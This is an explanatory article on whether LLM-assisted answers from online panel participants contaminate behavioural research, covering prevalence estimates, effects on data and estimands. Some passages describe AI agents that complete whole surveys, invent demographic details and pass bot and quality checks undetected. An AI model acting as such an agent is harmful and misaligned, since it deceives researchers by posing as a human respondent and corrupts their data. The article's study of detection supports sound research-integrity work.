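# AI-Assisted Answers in Behavioural Research: Contamination or Part of Human Behaviour?

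## Why are AI-assisted answers called contamination, and who questions the label?

Behavioural science is the study of how people think, judge, choose and act. Psychologists and economists gather much of their evidence from questionnaires and experiments, and participants now complete many of these online, at home, for a small payment. Some use a large language model (LLM) while they do so. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes prose. A participant may ask it to translate a question, tidy a sentence or supply the whole answer. An assisted answer is one that an LLM supplied or materially shaped. An unaided answer is one that a person gives without using an LLM at the time, even if that person has used LLMs before.

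Researchers usually treat AI-assisted answers as contamination, meaning that they make the data a less accurate measure of what the study set out to measure. Someone who wants to know what people remember about a subject, for example, learns little from text that ChatGPT wrote. But many of the same people use ChatGPT when they draft a letter to a landlord or worry about a rash, and a science of behaviour presumably has to describe that too. The word "contamination" fits assistance that participants hide from researchers more easily than it fits assistance that people use in everyday life, or the lasting effect that AI may have on people who are not using it at the time.

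### How online panels work

An online panel is a pool of paid participants recruited through a platform such as Prolific, CloudResearch or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researcher builds a survey in separate software, links to it from the platform, decides who may take part, and pays for each response plus a fee. In *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*, Prolific advertises more than 300 filters for selecting people and an average wait of two hours for complete results. Researchers see an identification number instead of a name, but Prolific has a third party verify each person's identity. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, counted about 102,000 active Prolific workers in the United States, 53,500 in the United Kingdom and 12,800 in Canada.

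The researcher approves or rejects each submission, and approval releases the payment. Rejections lower a participant's quality score and can lead to a loss of access to later studies, which Prolific describes as a "powerful deterrent" to using AI. The deterrent looks weak in practice. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records and found AI assistance in 1% of submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of those, compared with 99.7% of the rest.

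Behavioural science came to depend on panels because finding participants used to be slow. Stanley Milgram, known for his obedience experiments, advertised in a New Haven newspaper and offered four dollars for an hour. Later researchers turned to their own undergraduates. According to a history by CloudResearch, which sells access to participants, undergraduates at times made up the samples in as many as 80% of studies in fields like experimental psychology. Students were convenient but young, well educated and mostly Western. Online recruitment offered an alternative from the early 2010s.

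Dependence on crowdsourcing platforms varies by field. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, reviewed the quantitative papers that five British psychology journals published from 2021 to 2023. Of 1,293 samples, 36.6% came from crowdsourcing platforms. The share was 59% in the social psychology journal and 6% in the developmental one, where many participants are children. Panel samples are still unrepresentative, because the people on them tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than the populations they come from. Panels also removed the laboratory experimenter, who was close enough to notice what a participant was doing.

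### What "100% human" promises

Prolific offers behavioural scientists "100% human, ID-checked participants". In April 2026, the company announced a "100% Human Guarantee", under which it refunds researchers double the cost of any submission that its checks flag as the work of an AI agent, a program that can operate a browser and fill in a survey by itself (Osbourne, 2026).

Prolific's "100% human" guarantee applies only to studies that use the survey program Qualtrics with Prolific's bot checks switched on. It does not cover people who paste the questions into ChatGPT and copy back the replies. Prolific has a separate check for that behaviour but does not accept its results as grounds for a claim. So "100% human" means that a verified person is taking the survey, not that the person is answering unaided. Participants may not use ChatGPT or similar tools unless the researcher asks them to,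 according to Prolific's *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission*.

The company's advice to researchers, *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study*, calls the practice "AI-assisted participation" and suggests telling participants to answer in their own words because researchers want their genuine perspective. It adds that its recommended techniques for detecting AI use are not in themselves grounds for rejecting anyone.

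### A health quiz, and what can go wrong with it

Suppose a health service wants to find out how much adults understand about common illnesses. It recruits people through a panel and sends them ten multiple-choice questions to answer at home, such as whether antibiotics work against a cold or how long a fever can last before one should call a doctor. One participant is unsure about question four, opens ChatGPT in another tab, and gets it right.

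Whether her answer is bad data depends on the construct, the attribute that a test or question is supposed to measure. Her score overstates her health knowledge, but it may be quite accurate as a measure of her ability to reach a correct answer to a health question at home.

Researchers can make the choice precise by stating the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate for a defined population under defined conditions. It could be the mean number of correct answers among British adults who answer from memory, or the mean among the same adults when they use whatever sources they normally use. A researcher who writes only "the mean score of British adults" has not chosen between them.

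Researchers then use several kinds of validity to judge how well the study supports its conclusions. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that one thing caused another. Suppose the health service gives half the participants, chosen at random, a leaflet to read before the quiz. Without help, the leaflet group would average 7 out of 10 and the other group 5. But suppose 40% of the people without the leaflet, who find the quiz harder, ask a chatbot and score 10. Their group's average rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so the leaflet appears to have taught nobody anything. That conclusion is false, even though the randomisation is intact and the comparison of scores is fair.

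External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. If panel members consult chatbots more often than other people do, their average is a poor guide to everyone else's. Ecological validity is the degree to which the conditions and behaviour in a study resemble those of ordinary life. A supervised version of the health quiz, with all phones locked away, would measure memory well but would bear little resemblance to what parents do when a child has a fever at night. Consulting a chatbot spoils the quiz as a test of knowledge but may make it more like ordinary life.

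### The case for calling it pollution

In June 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reported in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that Mechanical Turk workers summarising scientific abstracts were making heavy use of LLMs. They called for ways to ensure "that human data remain human". Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) used a harsher word, "cheating", in the subtitle of *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*.

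Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) used "LLM Pollution" to mean the involvement of LLMs in online tasks intended to measure human responses. Their preprint, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, came from a group centred on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and was first posted in August 2025. *Nature Communications* published it in June 2026 as *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Both versions describe three variants of LLM Pollution: partial mediation, full delegation and spillover.

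**Partial mediation** is the use of an LLM for part of a study. In the quiz, one participant might have ChatGPT translate the questions from English, and another might ask it for the answers. In studies with open questions, people use it to improve their wording or to get ideas. Rilla and colleagues accept that some of this is innocent, but they object to its effect on the data. LLM text varies less than human text and leans towards the dominant patterns in the model's training data, which over-represent Western, educated and rich societies. Mixing it in pulls answers towards the middle and hides real differences between people. Using an LLM may also alter the thought processes that an experiment tries to influence, and the researcher usually cannot tell afterwards which answers were affected.

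This argument is strongest for free text, where LLMs can make participants' prose more uniform. On a multiple-choice quiz, the damage comes from correct answers that the participant did not know. Translation is harder to condemn, because a translated question may measure the health knowledge of someone with weak English better than the original does, provided the translation does not hint at the answer.

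**Full delegation** means that an AI agent completes the whole study with little or no human involvement. A participant starts the agent, which clicks through the consent form, states an age and an occupation, and answers all ten questions. If it meets a test designed to stop bots, it can briefly hand control back to the participant. Rilla and colleagues see no sharp line between a little help and total automation, but they regard the harm of full delegation as deeper because the researcher can no longer assume that the response reflects human thinking at all. Agents may also answer differently in different arms of an experiment because of patterns learned in training, so the leaflet could appear to have an effect even though no participant read it. One person can also run agents in many studies at once.

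Few people, if any, seem to defend this kind of delegation as data about the participant. A study of how people instruct agents would be different, because it would examine the instructing itself.

**Spillover** is the odd one out, because no LLM need be in use. It is a change in people's behaviour that comes from earlier use of LLMs, or from the belief that others use them. Rilla and colleagues describe three forms:

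- Anticipatory spillover occurs when, for example, a player in a game about trust suspects that the partner on the other side is a chatbot, and cooperates less or discloses less as a result.
- Residual spillover is a carry-over from past exposure, such as a participant who has picked up a chatbot's turns of phrase and now writes that way unprompted.
- Normative spillover is a shift in what people consider acceptable. As LLM use becomes ordinary at work and in school, participants may come to see nothing wrong with it in a study, even one that discourages it.

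The group counts these as pollution because they distort behaviour in ways the researcher did not plan and may not notice. They can also contribute to the other variants. For example, a stern warning against AI may deter some participants from delegating while persuading others that the study is full of bots.

The label fits residual spillover poorly, however. A participant might have learned from ChatGPT last winter that antibiotics do not work against colds, and now answer that question correctly from memory. If she had learned it from a pharmacist, nobody would call her answer contaminated. Her answer is unaided and reflects what she knows. It could mislead only in a study that estimates what people would know if LLMs had never existed, which is a rather unusual question for a health service to ask. The label fits the suspicious player in the trust game better, because the experimenter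 wanted to observe trust between people and observed something else.

### Who questions the label

Some of the doubts come from participants, many of whom do not share the researchers' view of what they are doing. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero in which people who used AI mostly wanted help expressing their thoughts, while many who did not use it considered it cheating. Staff at CloudResearch suspected that some participants see AI as a way to hand in better work. These motives count against "cheating" as a general description, though they do not make the answers usable.

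Another complaint is that the word covers too much. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) responded to the political scientist Sean Westwood, who had called LLMs a potential existential threat to online surveys. They argued that talk of "AI contamination" groups together people who get help with answers, agents that complete a survey when given a link, and agents that go undetected inside a managed panel, which is much harder. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal they sent the letter to rejected it. The distinction is still sound, but it concerns how large the threat is and doesn't address the assumption that assistance is a threat.

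Two of those authors had already helped to question that assumption. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) warned against conflating LLM use with cheating. They wrote that assistance might be beneficial in some studies, and that the line between "synthetic" and "human" data may blur as LLMs become part of how people write. They asked whether text written with a spellchecker is synthetic. They also explained that assistance can ruin a study because researchers often want to know how people summarise a text, and a good summary is no use to them if a person did not make it. They advised researchers to ask whether the data should represent human behaviour, preferences and opinions, and whether the diversity of those responses matters. LLM use is most likely to do harm if the answer to both is yes.

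Prolific drew a more positive conclusion from this research. *LLM use in research* (Denison, 2023), published on the company's website in October 2023, argued that it would be a mistake to treat LLM use as foul play in every study, and that it was worth investigating how researchers could "embrace" LLMs. The academic article had proposed only to explore how workers use them. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in researchers continuing to buy that access even when answers are AI-assisted, and the same page advertised a forthcoming tool for detecting LLM use. The suggestion may still be right, but the platform's default rule remains that participants should not use AI unless told otherwise.

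Rilla and colleagues, who coined the term "LLM Pollution", observe near the end of their preprint that using LLMs to think, communicate and solve problems may become the norm. They then ask when assisted behaviour stops being pollution and becomes "part of the ecological baseline we must account for". An ecological baseline is the normal, real-world conditions of behaviour that a study is supposed to reflect. They suggest that the long-term challenge may be to adapt theories to a world in which machines increasingly shape human reasoning.

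The published version keeps the question almost word for word. The November 2025 version of the preprint has "pollution" in quotation marks here and the journal text does not, which may be only copy-editing. Rilla and colleagues also added a sentence on the need to understand the wider dynamics of a society full of LLMs. They don't say in either version where the point lies. They still call mitigation essential for present methods, and they recommend asking participants to affirm that their responses are authentic.

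Lin's (2026) review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, addresses the same question. Lin writes that online researchers have for two decades treated careful, coherent responses as good data, and that this rule of thumb has failed now that AI agents pass nearly all the conventional checks. Lin adopts the same three pathways and grades studies by their exposure. Text-heavy tasks are at the highest risk, browser-based cognitive tests are becoming vulnerable, and supervised or identity-vetted settings are safer. Lin is most concerned about cases where an LLM shapes the process of responding and not just the wording of the answers. The proposed remedies include testing how much a result would change if some of the answers were contaminated.

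After making the case for contamination, Lin closes by asking when AI mediation should count as part of the baseline of human responding. To answer that, Lin thinks researchers must specify the "target cognitive system" in each study, that is, whether they are studying the person alone or the person together with the tools they use. In the health quiz, the health service would have to say which of the two it wanted to know about, and why, before anyone could classify the answer to question four. Looking at the answer, or even watching the participant open the other tab, would not be enough.

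## How common is AI assistance in studies, and what does it do to the data?

Sehgal and colleagues found a rate of 1% in matched chat histories, which is the best evidence on how often participants get help from AI. Other researchers have published figures of 9%, a third and 84%. These figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, in different tasks, on different platforms.

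### One submission in a hundred

Earlier estimates relied on asking people whether they used AI, or on indirect signs such as pasted text. Sehgal and colleagues had access to people's actual conversations with ChatGPT. For an unrelated study in early 2026, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. That summer the team invited the same people to upload their Prolific records, without telling them they were invited because of the earlier donation. The 408 people with usable records had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

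The team then checked each submission for messages that the worker had sent to ChatGPT between starting and finishing the study. Of all submissions, 12,564 (1.76%) had at least one. An LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified those exchanges by whether they concerned the study and whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer. It classified 7,100 submissions as assisted. Submissions did not count as assisted if the worker had only asked ChatGPT to polish an answer she had already written or to explain an instruction.

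To check the classifier, the lead author labelled a random 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand. His labels matched the classifier's on 88% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76. That is decent, though a second reader with no stake in the result would have made the check stronger. Classifier errors cannot change the estimated rate much, because it would be only 1.76% even if every overlapping message had been a request for help.

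Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. But they averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who asks for help once in a thousand submissions has roughly a five in six chance of doing so at least once in 1,750. Only 13.5% of the workers had help on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, made 64% of all the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, compared with six or seven for each of the others. Without those 21 people, the overall rate of assisted submissions falls to 0.40%.

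Most of the help was brief. 40% of assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT, and in the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time the study took. Participants seem to have asked for help when they got stuck on a question, rather than handing over the whole study. About 55% of assisted submissions included help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a preference, and 52% included help with knowledge or reasoning, with some including both. About half of assisted submissions involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed-format answers.

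The team detected no increase in AI assistance over more than three years, even though chatbots became much better and more popular. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and among people who used ChatGPT more in general.

The true figure may be higher. About three quarters of the donors also used another chatbot, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the team had no records from those. Deleted chats would presumably be missing too. Only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original study completed it and handed over their histories, and people willing to show researchers their chats may well be more scrupulous than those who are not. On the other hand, everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, unlike Prolific workers in general, which could have raised the figure. Sehgal and colleagues do not claim to know which bias is larger. Their result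 also covers only Prolific, which is one of the better platforms. Still, if other chatbots supplied as much help as ChatGPT did, the rate would be around 2%, far below a third.

### Why other estimates are higher

Two other teams used more indirect methods. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked roughly 800 Prolific users whether they had ever used an LLM to answer open-ended survey questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. The table compares their figures with those of the studies in the previous section.

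| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1.00% of submissions |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had such help at least once | 68.4% of workers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | People who said they had ever used AI on a Prolific study | 11.3% of workers |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they had used an LLM on open-ended questions | 34% of workers |
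| Asher and colleagues | People who pasted text or typed too little to have written their answers | About 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | People who reported AI use or whose copying and pasting suggested it | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on Mechanical Turk |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries that a classifier attributed to an LLM | 33% to 35% of summaries |
| Rilla and colleagues | People who tried to copy or paste anything on one page | 45% of participants |

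The 34% is the share of people who had *ever* used an LLM, so it should be compared with the 68.4%, not the 1%, and it is low by that comparison. Zulkey reports that about a quarter of the 800 used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% used it very often.

People seem to under-report their AI use. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers whom they had not selected for AI use. They asked roughly 500 of them directly whether they used AI and used a list experiment with the rest. In a list experiment, people see several statements and report only how many are true of them, so nobody can tell which ones. Only some people's lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference in average counts estimates the share of people it is true of. For example, averages of 1.50 without it and 1.64 with it would suggest about 14%. The list experiment estimated AI use at 14.2%, which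 was not significantly different from the 11.3% who admitted it when asked directly.

Both figures look too low. About 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of the weekly users whose chat histories the team examined had used it on a study. If those users were typical of weekly users, then at least 43% of all workers have used it on a study at some point (0.63 × 0.68). Some workers may be lying, but the list experiment, which removes most of the reason to lie, barely raised the figure. Others might have forgotten, for example if they asked ChatGPT for help twice in 2,000 studies.

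The choice of task explains the estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues. In 2023, they asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts, partly because this task is laborious for people and easy for LLMs. Their result was an important early warning, but few psychology studies involve such tedious work. Lin's statement that reported use approaches one third also concerns text-rich crowd work.

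The Max Planck group's 45% comes from a pilot study that recorded whether people tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, so it is not an estimate of AI use. In its preprint, the group described "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but in the published article it said only that the copying and pasting suggested potential cases. People also copy and paste for other reasons, such as looking up a word or drafting an answer elsewhere. Among summaries whose writers had copied or pasted, Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier attributed only 55% to an LLM. In the Max Planck group's main study, which blocked pasting and included several checks for bots, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. The group did find some pilot answers that plainly came from an LLM, but the total number is unknown.

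The keystroke studies are harder to explain away. Asher and colleagues analysed 928 participants in three Prolific studies from mid-2025 and compared each suspicious answer with the recorded keystrokes to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% had submitted something they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them, though this might include text from another person as well as from AI. The 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific is consistent with this but adds little, because it is only four people out of 50, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. They suspected one person out of 50 in a longer version of the same survey, and none in a version that asked people not to use AI.

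Open-ended questions probably account for part of the difference between 9% and 1%. Assisted submissions with free-form answers made up about 0.6% of all the submissions Sehgal and colleagues observed. If a fifth of the studies asked for such answers, which is only a guess, the rate within those studies would be about 3%. Researchers who ask people to write should therefore expect more assistance than average, perhaps several times more.

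Xu and Malkin suspected LLM use by 41 of the 49 people who took their basic survey on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of participants on the platform had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together. None of the Prolific participants had closely related addresses. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures now matter mainly to people reading older studies.

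### What assistance does to the answers

The most common finding about AI-assisted texts is that they resemble each other more than unassisted ones do. Veselovsky and colleagues scored summaries for homogeneity, and those that their classifier attributed to an LLM scored 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the rest. The LLM summaries were also better by one measure, keeping 40% of the important keywords from the original abstract, compared with 31% for the human ones. The homogeneity result is somewhat circular, because the classifier picks out summaries that resemble LLM text, and texts that resemble the same thing tend to resemble each other. When the team discouraged LLM use and reduced it substantially, the summaries as a whole did not become significantly more varied.

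The drone survey illustrates this sameness. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. People they did not suspect of using an LLM often named someone close to them, such as a dead relative, or a performer like Taylor Swift. Of the 46 suspected LLM users, 16 chose a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, the suspected answers were longer and covered a median of four themes instead of one, but they were more similar to each other in wording and meaning. The other participants were nearly three times as likely to say they wanted their data deleted.

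But these comparisons have a serious weakness. From the rates that Xu and Malkin report, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all of the other participants came from Prolific. The two groups would probably have differed even if nobody had used an LLM. The fondness for Turing is hard to explain by the difference in platforms, but careless clicking, rather than AI, could easily explain why suspected users were more comfortable with drones filming them in their bedrooms.

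Zhang, Xu and Alvero studied sensitive topics by comparing human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with text that LLMs produced. The LLM text was more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more language that dehumanised Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. LLM answers can therefore lead a researcher to underestimate prejudice. Suppose 20% of people write something hostile and LLMs never do. The researcher will find hostility in about 13% of the answers if LLMs write a third of them, and in 19.8% if LLMs write only 1%.

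This comparison was between people and LLMs, not between people with and without help from one. Someone who has a strong opinion and asks ChatGPT to phrase it may keep most of the opinion and lose only the rudeness. In Zulkey's article, Xu is similarly less worried about people who use an LLM to sharpen a view they already hold than about people who borrow its account of what others think.

AI assistance can raise scores on ability tests a lot. The participants whom Asher and colleagues identified scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to take an average person to about the 93rd percentile. But their ratings of related statements on questionnaire scales were less consistent. Similarly, Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of their suspected LLM users passed a simple reading check that chatbots answer easily, compared with 91% of everyone else. They suspect that some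 people use an LLM for the written questions and click through the rest without reading, so a single submission could contain both an answer that is too good and many that are worthless.

Researchers mostly care about whether this changes their conclusions. Asher and colleagues simulated experiments with the amount of assistance they had found and concluded that it could shrink effects by 10% and raise the number of participants needed by up to 30%. Sehgal and colleagues describe one simulation in which 10% assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The same reduction would occur if a tenth of participants did not respond to the treatment at all. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so this reduction alone multiplies it by (0.40 / 0.36)², an increase of about 23%. Researchers already face this kind of problem when participants don't pay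 attention.

AI assistance distorts results more when one group uses it more than the other. In the leaflet experiment from the previous section, the effect vanished when 40% of the people without a leaflet asked a chatbot. If 9% of them did so, the gap between the groups would shrink from 2 points to 1.55, a loss of more than a fifth. If 9% of both groups did so, the gap would be 1.82. If only 1% of the people without a leaflet did so, the gap would be 1.95, a change too small to notice.

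AI assistance can also bias estimates upwards. Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick projected that assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate an estimate by 2.3 percentage points, according to Sehgal and colleagues. To have that effect, the assisted responses would have to differ from the others by about 52 points (0.044 × 52 ≈ 2.3). A gap that large can occur when nearly all LLMs give the same answer to a question that divides people, but it is not typical.

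Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, asked participants on several platforms how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Participants who failed the team's tests for AI gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The average on Mechanical Turk was far higher than among people the researchers had surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer significant once they removed the suspect responses. They treat this as evidence that AI responses can distort a survey. They may be right, but people who use AI on surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do. If some of those who failed the tests were people using a chatbot, excluding them would remove sincere opinions from the data.

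### How serious is the threat?

The debate over how serious the problem is mostly concerns AI agents that complete whole surveys. In 2025, Westwood built one that gave coherent answers and passed nearly all the usual quality checks. He wrote in his abstract that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response" (quoted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

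Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, extended the question from surveys to behavioural experiments. Westwood and Frederick replied with an audit of one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI, and called the contamination "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues objected that Westwood had withheld his agent's code, that the audit came without its questionnaire or sampling method, and that nothing showed that Westwood and Frederick had first applied routine quality controls. They also argued that an agent on a real panel would have to build a believable history there and avoid detection across many studies.

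Two of those critics, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and David Rothschild, a former adviser to the company, also worked on the largest attempt to count agents. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less everywhere else. Even the suspicious responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of LLMs, because their quality was poor. When the team ran real LLM agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. The differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms were several times larger than any effect of AI.

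Prolific paid for this study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The academic authors said that Prolific did not pay them. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because Prolific has not let outside researchers examine the tool. His objection is fair, and Gordon and Rothschild make much the same one against him. In a pilot, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 people. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how well the tool detects agents unlike those the team tried.

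Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, who work at universities, published an independent check. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to find out how often real humans fail, and kept the five tests that best separated humans from agents. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of participants on Prolific (not a statistically significant difference), 41% on Mechanical Turk, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms. The platform figures are well above Gordon's 1%, but they probably include some people behaving badly as well as agents, because pasting an answer from a chatbot or anywhere else can be enough to fail. The tests may also miss people who use an LLM for only part of an answer.

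Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and the psychologist Justin Sulik think the worry about AI distracts from a bigger problem with human participants. Both spoke to the Association for Psychological Science for *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Litman's team studied Mechanical Turk accounts that other researchers might have taken for bots. When shown a picture of an aubergine, most of the people behind those accounts called it a "brinjal", the Indian English word, rather than the American "eggplant". The team then met some of them on video and found real people, often with limited English, who were trying to earn money from American surveys. Litman's research ran from 2018 to 2023, so it is better evidence about the earlier worry over bots than about the current worry over AI.

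Sulik said that between 5% and 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform, and that researchers have to accept this. He had already argued that platforms aren't responsible for guaranteeing good data in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024). He said of Westwood's agent that "just because it's possible doesn't mean that it's common". Sulik also co-wrote the study that Prolific paid for.

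People who sell access to participants agree, which is in their commercial interest. Gordon wrote in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that the threat had been exaggerated. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley (2026), called the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now. In the same letter, he used the study to argue that a good respondent costs $8.26 on panels like Prolific's and $74.43 on rival marketplaces.

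An older survey offers some support to both camps. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), the Pew Research Center examined 11,114 responses collected in November 2024 from a marketplace rather than a panel like Prolific. About 18% of the respondents failed trap questions. When asked what politicians should know about their lives, some typed gibberish and others wrote things like "Pizza", which is the problem Litman and Sulik describe. But Pew's researchers added a category for "Probable AI" only after people had coded the benchmark answers, and those coders had put the AI answers under "relevant", mistaking them for good answers as Westwood warned.

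On present evidence, agents can do what Westwood says they can, but his critics are right that few are doing it on the better panels. The reason may be partly economic. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never caught it, but completing a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23. That gap offers little protection if AI keeps getting cheaper to run, and Litman himself expects that agents could become a real threat "within a short time". No one in this dispute has shown that the problem is large enough to make online studies useless today.

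### Regular users who mostly answer unaided

In September 2026, Sehgal and colleagues recontacted some of the 2,500 workers they had surveyed and asked how often they used ChatGPT. Of the 500 who replied, 63% said they used it at least weekly and 32% at least daily. But weekly users who donated their histories had used it for only 1% of their submissions.

Participants may have several reasons not to use AI in a study. Prolific forbids it by default, many participants regard it as cheating, and most survey questions take less time to answer than to put to ChatGPT. These reasons don't apply to someone at home with a worrying symptom or a difficult letter to write. A parent who asks ChatGPT about a child's fever will probably still answer a paid quiz about fevers from memory. The quiz would measure her own knowledge fairly well, but it would be a poor guide to what she did when her child was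 ill.

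## When is an assisted answer an error, and when is it data?

A parent who answers a fever quiz from memory, but would ask ChatGPT if her own child were ill, has two answers to the same question. Y(0) is her score for the answer she gives unaided, and Y(1) is her score for the one she gives with an LLM, where 1 is correct and 0 is wrong. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Both are facts about her, but a researcher sees only one of them on any one occasion. The researcher can call either one an error only after deciding which quantity the study should estimate. The article *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study needs this decision, and that researchers should state the target in terms that don't depend on any statistical model.

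### One question, three averages

The unaided average is the mean of Y(0) across the population. The everyday average is the mean when people use LLMs as they normally do, so it averages Y(1) for those who would consult one and Y(0) for the rest. The observed average is the mean of the answers the study records, whatever help participants had.

Suppose that participants have help with a share *s* of the answers in the study, and that help raises the average on those answers by *g*. In everyday life they would have help with a share *e*, and it would raise the average there by *h*. Then:

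- observed average = unaided average + *s* × *g*
- everyday average = unaided average + *e* × *h*

The observed average is biased by *s* × *g* as an estimate of the unaided average, and by *s* × *g* − *e* × *h* as an estimate of the everyday average. If help makes the same difference in the study and in everyday life, the second bias simplifies to (*s* − *e*) × *g*.

In a hypothetical version of the health quiz, people get 50% of the questions right unaided and 90% with an LLM. They use an LLM for 1% of answers in the study, about the rate that Sehgal and colleagues found across submissions, and would use one for 40% of such questions in daily life.

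| Average | Share of answers with help | Correct answers | Error if 50.4% stands for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0% | 50.0% | 0.4 points too high |
| Observed in the study | 1% | 50.4% | None |
| Everyday | 40% | 66.0% | 15.6 points too low |

A researcher who believes that assistance is part of normal life might keep the assisted answers. Here, keeping them raises the estimate from 50% to 50.4%, which is one fortieth of the way to the everyday figure of 66%. The resulting estimate does not measure everyday behaviour, and it barely differs from the estimate of unaided knowledge obtained by deleting the assisted answers.

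The 40% figure is invented. The Pew Research Center reports that around half of US adults use AI chatbots and that 24% use them daily, but those shares of people don't measure how many health questions people ask chatbots.

The 16-point difference between the unaided and everyday averages is the effect of having an LLM available, averaged over occasions when people ask it and when they don't. The effect of asking is 40 points (16 / 0.40). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the effect of offering access the "intention-to-treat effect" and the effect on people who take up the offer the "complier average causal effect". It recommends reporting them separately because they answer different questions. A government deciding whether to provide a health chatbot would need the 16-point figure, while a parent deciding whether to open one would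 need the 40-point figure.

People probably ask a chatbot when they are stuck, but the calculation so far assumes that those who ask know as much as those who don't. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people know the answer to a question, and 400 of the rest ask a chatbot that is right nine times in ten. Then 360 of those 400 will get the answer right, and the everyday figure will be 86%. The rate of asking is still 40% and the chatbot is no more accurate than before, so a researcher who wants the everyday figure has to find out who asks as well as how often.

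### Why an effect of 0.40 falls to 0.36

In the simulation from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the effect falls from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of answers are assisted. We would expect this drop if an LLM gives the same answers whichever group the participant is in. Nine tenths of the answers would show the full effect and one tenth would show none, so the average would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36.

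The estimate of 0.36 is smaller than the effect on people who answer for themselves, which is 0.40. But suppose that in daily life people ask an LLM 40% of the time, and that the treatment doesn't affect the LLM's answers. The everyday effect is then 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24, so 0.36 is too large. A modest amount of assistance can therefore make the same experiment underestimate the unassisted effect and overestimate the everyday one.

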